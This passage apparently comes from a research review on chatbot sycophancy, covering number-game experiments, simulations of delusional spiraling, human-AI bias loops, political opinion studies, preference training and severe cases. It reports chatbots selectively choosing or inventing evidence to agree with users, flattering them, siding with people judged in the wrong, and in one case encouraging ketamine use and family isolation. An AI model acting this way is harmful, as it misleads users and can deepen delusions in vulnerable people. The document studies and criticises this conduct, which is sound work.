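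In the number game, though, users seem to have learned much less from the sequences than the theory's perfect reasoner would. Suppose their confidence started at 75. This is a guess, but the group with random sequences must have averaged at least 57, because it lost 57 points. A rise of 9.5 points over two sequences would then mean that each one multiplied users' odds by about 1.35. The multiplier in the worked example was 5, and for some guesses it should be far larger. Even numbers up to 100 can form 125,000 sequences of three, but only 48 of these go up by two. A perfect reasoner who believed the chatbot was drawing at random from the sequences that fit the true rule would be almost certain of "even numbers going up by two" after one more confirming example.

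Perhaps some people suspected that the chatbot was following their lead, or they were cautious. The experiment supports the prediction that confidence rises, but doesn't show that Batista and Griffiths are right about why. People might also feel surer simply because three rounds passed and nothing contradicted them. A better test would be to tell half of the users how the chatbot chooses its sequences. If the theory is right, their confidence should stop rising.

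### Sycophancy or following instructions

The confirming chatbot gave no false information about which sequences fit the rule. This distinguishes the problem from confident errors and from models that drop correct answers when a user objects. It also makes "sycophancy" less obviously the right word for what the ordinary chatbot did.

A person who says "I think it goes up by two" and then waits for another sequence could want to test the guess or see an example of it. Batista and Griffiths list this ambiguity among several possible reasons a chatbot confirms the user's hypothesis. Training on human ratings may also reward agreement, and a model that predicts likely text may favor examples that fit what the user has just said.

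An even simpler possibility is that a language model asked for three even numbers tends to produce a tidy sequence like 8-10-12 whatever the user has guessed. The ordinary chatbot's results resembled the confirming chatbot's, and Batista and Griffiths infer from this that the ordinary chatbot was following people's guesses. To establish that, they would need to show that the sequences change with the guess, for instance by giving the model the same game with different guesses or none.

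Language models favor confirming examples even when there is no user to agree with. Jhaveri and colleagues had 11 models play a similar game alone, proposing sequences and learning whether each one fit the rule. For every ten sequences that fit its current guess, each model tried between one and seven that didn't. The ordinary chatbot may therefore have treated the user's guess much as it would have treated its own.

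Praise, which most people think of as sycophancy, may matter less than the chatbot's choice of evidence. People whose chatbot praised them found the rule slightly more often than people with an ordinary chatbot. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political views by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If a developer removed the flattery but left the selection of facts alone, the chatbot might seem more objective and mislead people just as much.

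### From number sequences to real questions

In a number game, the researchers know the right answer and can choose a rule that most people's first guess will miss. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task was abstract and had low stakes. They suggest that political and social beliefs might be harder to shift, or that chatbots trained to avoid offense might confirm such beliefs more readily.

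*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) provides the best evidence that something similar happens with ordinary questions. It reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. When people wrote a search term to learn about topics such as caffeine or nuclear energy, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned toward one answer, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean toward what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of people said they had chosen their words to confirm their beliefs.

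The wording of a query affected what people believed afterward. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". People's later opinions leaned toward the query they had been given, even though the answers mentioned the other side. For nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, the two groups' opinions differed by about half a standard deviation. In another study, Dutch students searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about the benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about the risks.

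These studies support the claim that slanted requests return slanted evidence and that people don't fully correct for the slant. They can't show that people moved away from the truth, because caffeine has both benefits and risks. Another limitation is that the researchers supplied the narrow queries in the ChatGPT study, while most people's own search terms were neutral.

A confirming chatbot could be worse outside the lab in one respect. Someone who thinks every bus on the road goes to the station will eventually board one that doesn't and discover the mistake. If they instead ask a chatbot for examples, and it mentions only buses that do go there, they lose that chance to find out. The chatbot can then sustain a guess that is too broad as easily as one that is too narrow. People normally have other sources of information, but a three-round game can't show how often they use them, or what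 happens over the much longer conversations that other researchers have simulated.

### What a chatbot or its user could do differently

The random sequences worked because the user's guess had no influence on them. A chatbot can't copy this exactly for a real question, since it has no list of examples known to fit the truth. But it can look for evidence without considering what the user hopes to hear.

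At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026, *Ask Don't Tell*) gave three models the same debatable claims as questions ("Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?") and as statements. Two of the models also graded all the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored much higher, especially when the statement began with "I believe" or "I am convinced". Turning a statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the user's opinion.

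Part of this difference comes from the measure, because a reply can't agree too readily with someone who hasn't taken a side. The claims also had no clear answers, so the results don't show whether the replies became more accurate. Still, anyone can easily try the remedy by asking "What rule could produce these numbers?" before mentioning a guess.

A chatbot can also give a broader answer than the user asked for. Leung and Urminsky told one chatbot to give the most relevant answer to people's questions about age and mental ability, and another to cover several perspectives. The broader answers changed what people believed, and users rated them just as useful and relevant. This is encouraging for developers who worry that users will dislike balance. But when most of the evidence is on one side, an answer that lists equal numbers of pros and cons could also mislead.

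Asking more questions won't necessarily help. In a small study by Leung and Urminsky, people who searched twice ended up with beliefs as closely tied to their original ones as people who searched once. Asking people beforehand to consider what the opposite search would have shown them roughly halved the effect of a slanted search term.

Users can also look for examples that ought to fail. Branchini and colleagues trained 60 people to list the features of 2-4-6, write down the opposite of each, and test sequences with the opposite feature. Of these people, 78% found the rule in Wason's original puzzle within three attempts, compared with 37% of untrained people. Listing the features without their opposites made almost no difference. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted this method and a related one for language models, and the models' average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

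Whether considering an opposite helps depends on which opposite it is. In earlier experiments that Branchini and colleagues describe, about 75% of people solved the puzzle when they also saw 6-4-2 as an example that broke the rule, but only about 20% did when they saw 4-4-4 instead. Someone with a real question doesn't know in advance which contrast will matter, so they may need to try several.

With a chatbot, this means proposing a test instead of asking for another example. A user who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" could ask "Does 6-4-2 fit?" or "Does 10-40-12 fit?" In Batista and Griffiths' game, the answer to either question would be yes, which would disprove the guess.

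## Beliefs and biases that grow over repeated exchanges

In the number game, Batista and Griffiths gave people only two new examples after their first guess. Conversations with chatbots can last far longer, and each reply can change what the user writes next. Someone who leans slightly toward a belief may get a reply that supports it, then state the belief more firmly and get more support. Researchers have used a simulation and several sets of experiments to test whether such loops can turn a weak belief into a strong one.

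### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the loop with a user who reasons perfectly. The user has to decide between two claims, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous", and starts out undecided. In the simulation, the first claim is true. Each round has four steps:

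1. The user states one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts from the world. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
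4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

With these numbers, each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. One reply in favor of the claim raises an undecided user's belief in it to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a growing belief in the false claim, and call it catastrophic if the belief reaches 99% within 100 rounds. An undecided user reaches that level after receiving 12 more replies for the claim than against it.

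They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. When no replies were sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were very rare and came only from unlucky runs of misleading facts. When 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common. When all were, half of the users spiraled.

The paper shows the two lower rates only on a chart, but its settings allow a rough calculation. If the conversations never ended, about 0.8% of users would reach 99% confidence in the false claim with an impartial chatbot, and about 3% with a chatbot at 10% sycophancy. The rates over 100 rounds would be somewhat lower.

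### The tipping point

The loop arises because the user's belief affects the evidence they get. Let p be the user's belief in the false claim and π the share of replies that are sycophantic. Then:

chance that a reply supports the false claim = 0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

An impartial reply supports the false claim 40% of the time, whatever the user thinks. A sycophantic reply supports it whenever the user has just stated it, which happens with probability p. Once the overall chance that a reply supports the claim passes 50%, the next reply is more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it. The table shows how strong the belief has to be for this to happen, and includes a similar calculation for a chatbot that never invents facts.

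| Sycophantic replies | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 90% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

At 10%, the evidence always pulls the user toward the truth on average, but less strongly than an impartial chatbot's evidence would, so more users reach 99% through bad luck. At 50%, two misleading replies at the start are enough to take the user past the tipping point. The tipping point also explains why the simulated users polarized, with some quickly becoming sure of the truth and others equally sure of the falsehood.

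### True facts and warnings

A chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose which ones to report. When a user has just stated the false claim, an impartial reply supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic reply supports it whenever at least one of the two available facts does, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). In the simulation, truthfulness made spirals rarer, but they were still significantly more common at 10% sycophancy than with an impartial chatbot.

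The simulation may understate this problem. Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot only two facts per round for convenience, and often neither supported the false claim. With ten facts, at least one would support it 99.4% of the time, and a truthful chatbot could mislead users almost as well as one that made things up.

The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. This user tries to infer both the rate of sycophancy and which claim is true from the replies. If the user knew that half of the replies were sycophantic, agreement should multiply their odds by only 1.14 instead of 1.5. Disagreement should still count in full, because a sycophantic chatbot that can invent facts never disagrees.

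Warned users spiraled much less often, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, spirals became rarer again because the flattery was so obvious. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that invented facts, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. A truthful chatbot sometimes has to contradict the user, which makes it look impartial.

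The remaining risk must still be small, because a user who starts undecided and has an accurate picture of the source can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. The warned user considers every sycophancy rate equally likely, so this limit applies to the average across all rates, and the risk at a particular rate could exceed it. The most dramatic result, in which half of users spiral, therefore requires a user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot.

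Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." Real warnings would probably work less well than the simulated one, because the simulated user who is warned knows exactly how the chatbot picks its replies and draws the right conclusion from each one, while people who read a notice at the bottom of a chat window learn only that the chatbot might flatter them.

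### How much the simulation leaves out

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen in reality. The phrase "formally prove" in the headline is too strong for a set of simulations.

In the model, the user's only source of information is the chatbot. If half of the user's evidence came from impartial sources of equal quality, a chatbot with 30% sycophancy would affect them like one with 15%, which is too low to create a tipping point. The modeled chatbot also finds new facts in every round. A real one would start repeating itself, and a careful user wouldn't count the same fact twice, although the radiologists and Danish doctors did something similar to double-counting with an AI's predictions.

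The level of sycophancy in real chatbots is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% from a study by Fanous and colleagues. But Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the study also counted cases in which the model gave way to a user who was right. Its 58% average therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot picks evidence to please the user.

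*AI Pandering* comes closer to testing the assumption. Language models posed as users with different politics and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users. However, Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI tends to push people toward mainstream and expert opinion. Both could be true if chatbots soften the expert view for a skeptical user without abandoning it.

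The simulated chatbot's sycophancy also stays constant. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reports that Gallacher and colleagues have since extended the model with a feedback loop that affects the chatbot too.

### A slight bias that an algorithm enlarged

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used real people instead of simulated ones. Its series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, tested whether a bias could pass from people to an algorithm and back to other people.

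In the main experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition algorithm on these participants' 5,000 answers, and it then classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

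The algorithm enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers were completely random except that 53% of them were "sad", guessing "sad" 53% of the time would be right only 50.2% of the time, while always guessing "sad" would be right 53% of the time. When the researchers trained the algorithm on random answers of which 53% were "sad", it classified every set as sad. When they trained it on the correct answers, with just enough changed to make 53% "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points.

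Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change theirs. Their initial answers became steadily more biased, with the share of "sad" answers rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. Because they gave these answers before seeing the algorithm's answer for that set, they must have learned the bias rather than copied individual answers.

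### Human partners and swapped labels

Other groups did the same task with answers from people who had seen the first group's answers before judging new sets. The researchers also misled some participants about whether the answers came from people or an algorithm.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after disagreement | "Sad" answers, first block to last |
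|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Algorithm | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | Algorithm | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change |

People changed their answers about twice as often when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, disagreed with them, and nearly three times as often if the answers actually came from people. Both believing the source was an algorithm and seeing the algorithm's more biased answers contributed to the growing bias.

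The human partners answered "sad" only about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the algorithm, so participants had much less bias to learn from them. Participants who saw the algorithm's answers but thought they came from a person still became more biased. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that people are immune to one another's biases.

Glickman and Sharot also ran the loop only once. They didn't train a new algorithm on the answers of the people who had become more biased, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. Without retraining, participants might have leveled off near the algorithm's 65%.

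### An accurate algorithm and a real image generator

The same kind of learning can help people. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one that made equally large errors in both directions.

People again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. The researchers measured equally strong effects from the two algorithms, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

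The effects grew with practice. In follow-up studies with 50 people each, participants worked with a single algorithm for five blocks. An accurate algorithm reduced their errors by 3.6 points, while a biased one increased their bias by 5.0 points.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated images, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% beforehand. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share hardly changed.

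This result is harder to interpret, because the question has no definite right answer and participants had just seen many pictures labelled as financial managers. Some may have answered with those pictures in mind without changing their view of the profession.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the dot and image experiments with similar results, but these replications were not independent and don't show how long the bias lasts. The later review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites the work as evidence that AI can shape judgment over time, though the longest session of the face task covered only a few hundred judgments. The effect of the AI label also seems to depend on the setting, since the label had the opposite effect on the Danish family doctors.

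### Political opinions after a short chat

Chatbots that give arguments and facts may influence people differently from an algorithm that only answers "sad" or "happy". Rathje and colleagues tested this with political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Two further experiments added newer models and other topics, including abortion and immigration.

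According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made people's opinions 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points. It also led people to rate themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. Rathje and colleagues didn't test whether further conversations would produce similar increases, as a spiral would require.

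GPT-4o with no special instructions didn't make opinions significantly more extreme. This is the most important qualification when applying the results to ordinary use, because most people don't instruct a chatbot to agree with them. The finding doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one when a user makes their views clear over many conversations.

Accounts differ on whether the questioning chatbot moderated people's opinions. According to the paper's abstract, it made people less extreme and less certain, and Iyer reports a 2.3-point drop in extremity compared with the control group. But Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that it lowered neither extremity nor certainty. The evidence that agreement strengthens opinions is therefore more consistent than the evidence that disagreement weakens them.

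### Being in the right

People also ask chatbots for advice about arguments with friends, partners and colleagues. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

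They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. All participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one.

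| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or between replies labeled as coming from an AI and from a human, although people trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI. This is another case in which general distrust of AI gave people little protection, though telling people that a reply comes from an AI isn't the same as warning them about sycophancy.

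The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people feel less right, rather than sycophantic replies making them feel more right. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologize, so being less willing to repair the relationship isn't always an error. The imagined disputes are clearer, since the forum had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong.

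### When users reward agreement

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and the first imagined dispute, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot for similar questions. Some described the chatbot as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view.

This could create a second loop, between users and developers. Users give agreeable replies higher ratings, developers train the next model on those ratings, and the new model agrees more. In theory, a small preference is enough. Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over an equally good critical one 55% of the time. In a common form of preference training, the developer first turns such choices into a score, then trains the model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for changing too much. With ideal training,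 the effect on the model is:

new odds of an agreeable reply = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the model started at even odds, it will agree 55% of the time when β is 1, as the raters would, and 88% of the time when β is 0.1. Like the algorithm that judged faces, the model can end up with a much stronger bias than the people whose choices it learned from.

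The experiments measured only the first part of this loop. Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't test this by training one. Yang and colleagues compared training stages and found that preference training added little sycophancy to the small models they tested, which gives some reason to doubt the claim.

Companies can also respond to users without retraining models on user ratings. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* says that OpenAI made GPT-5 more sycophantic after pressure from users. But Hedrih mentions an earlier case in which concern about sycophancy led to the withdrawal of an update to a popular model. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

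### Severe cases

Chandra and colleagues begin their paper with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The paper also cites almost 300 cases of "AI psychosis" or delusional spiraling collected by the Human Line Project, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

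These numbers show that the problem is real for some people, but not how common it is or how often a chatbot caused it. Some of those affected might have become delusional anyway, and other cases may have gone unnoticed. Researchers could not ethically settle this with an experiment that tries to produce delusions.

Chat logs provide more direct evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, for example by telling them that an idea could be worth billions. Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. But a user who announces a great discovery gives a chatbot more to flatter, so the logs can't show how much of the belief came from the flattery.

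In the simulation, suspecting a chatbot of flattery protects nearly everyone from spiraling. But Torres and Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. Real people may notice flattery but fail to discount it, or they may keep going for reasons other than biased evidence, such as enjoying the praise or spending too much time with the chatbot.

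Isolation could also make matters worse. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) discusses "epistemic drift", Morrin and colleagues' term for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality. A person who stops trusting other sources, or stops talking to their family as Torres did, loses the impartial evidence that could have offset the chatbot's replies.
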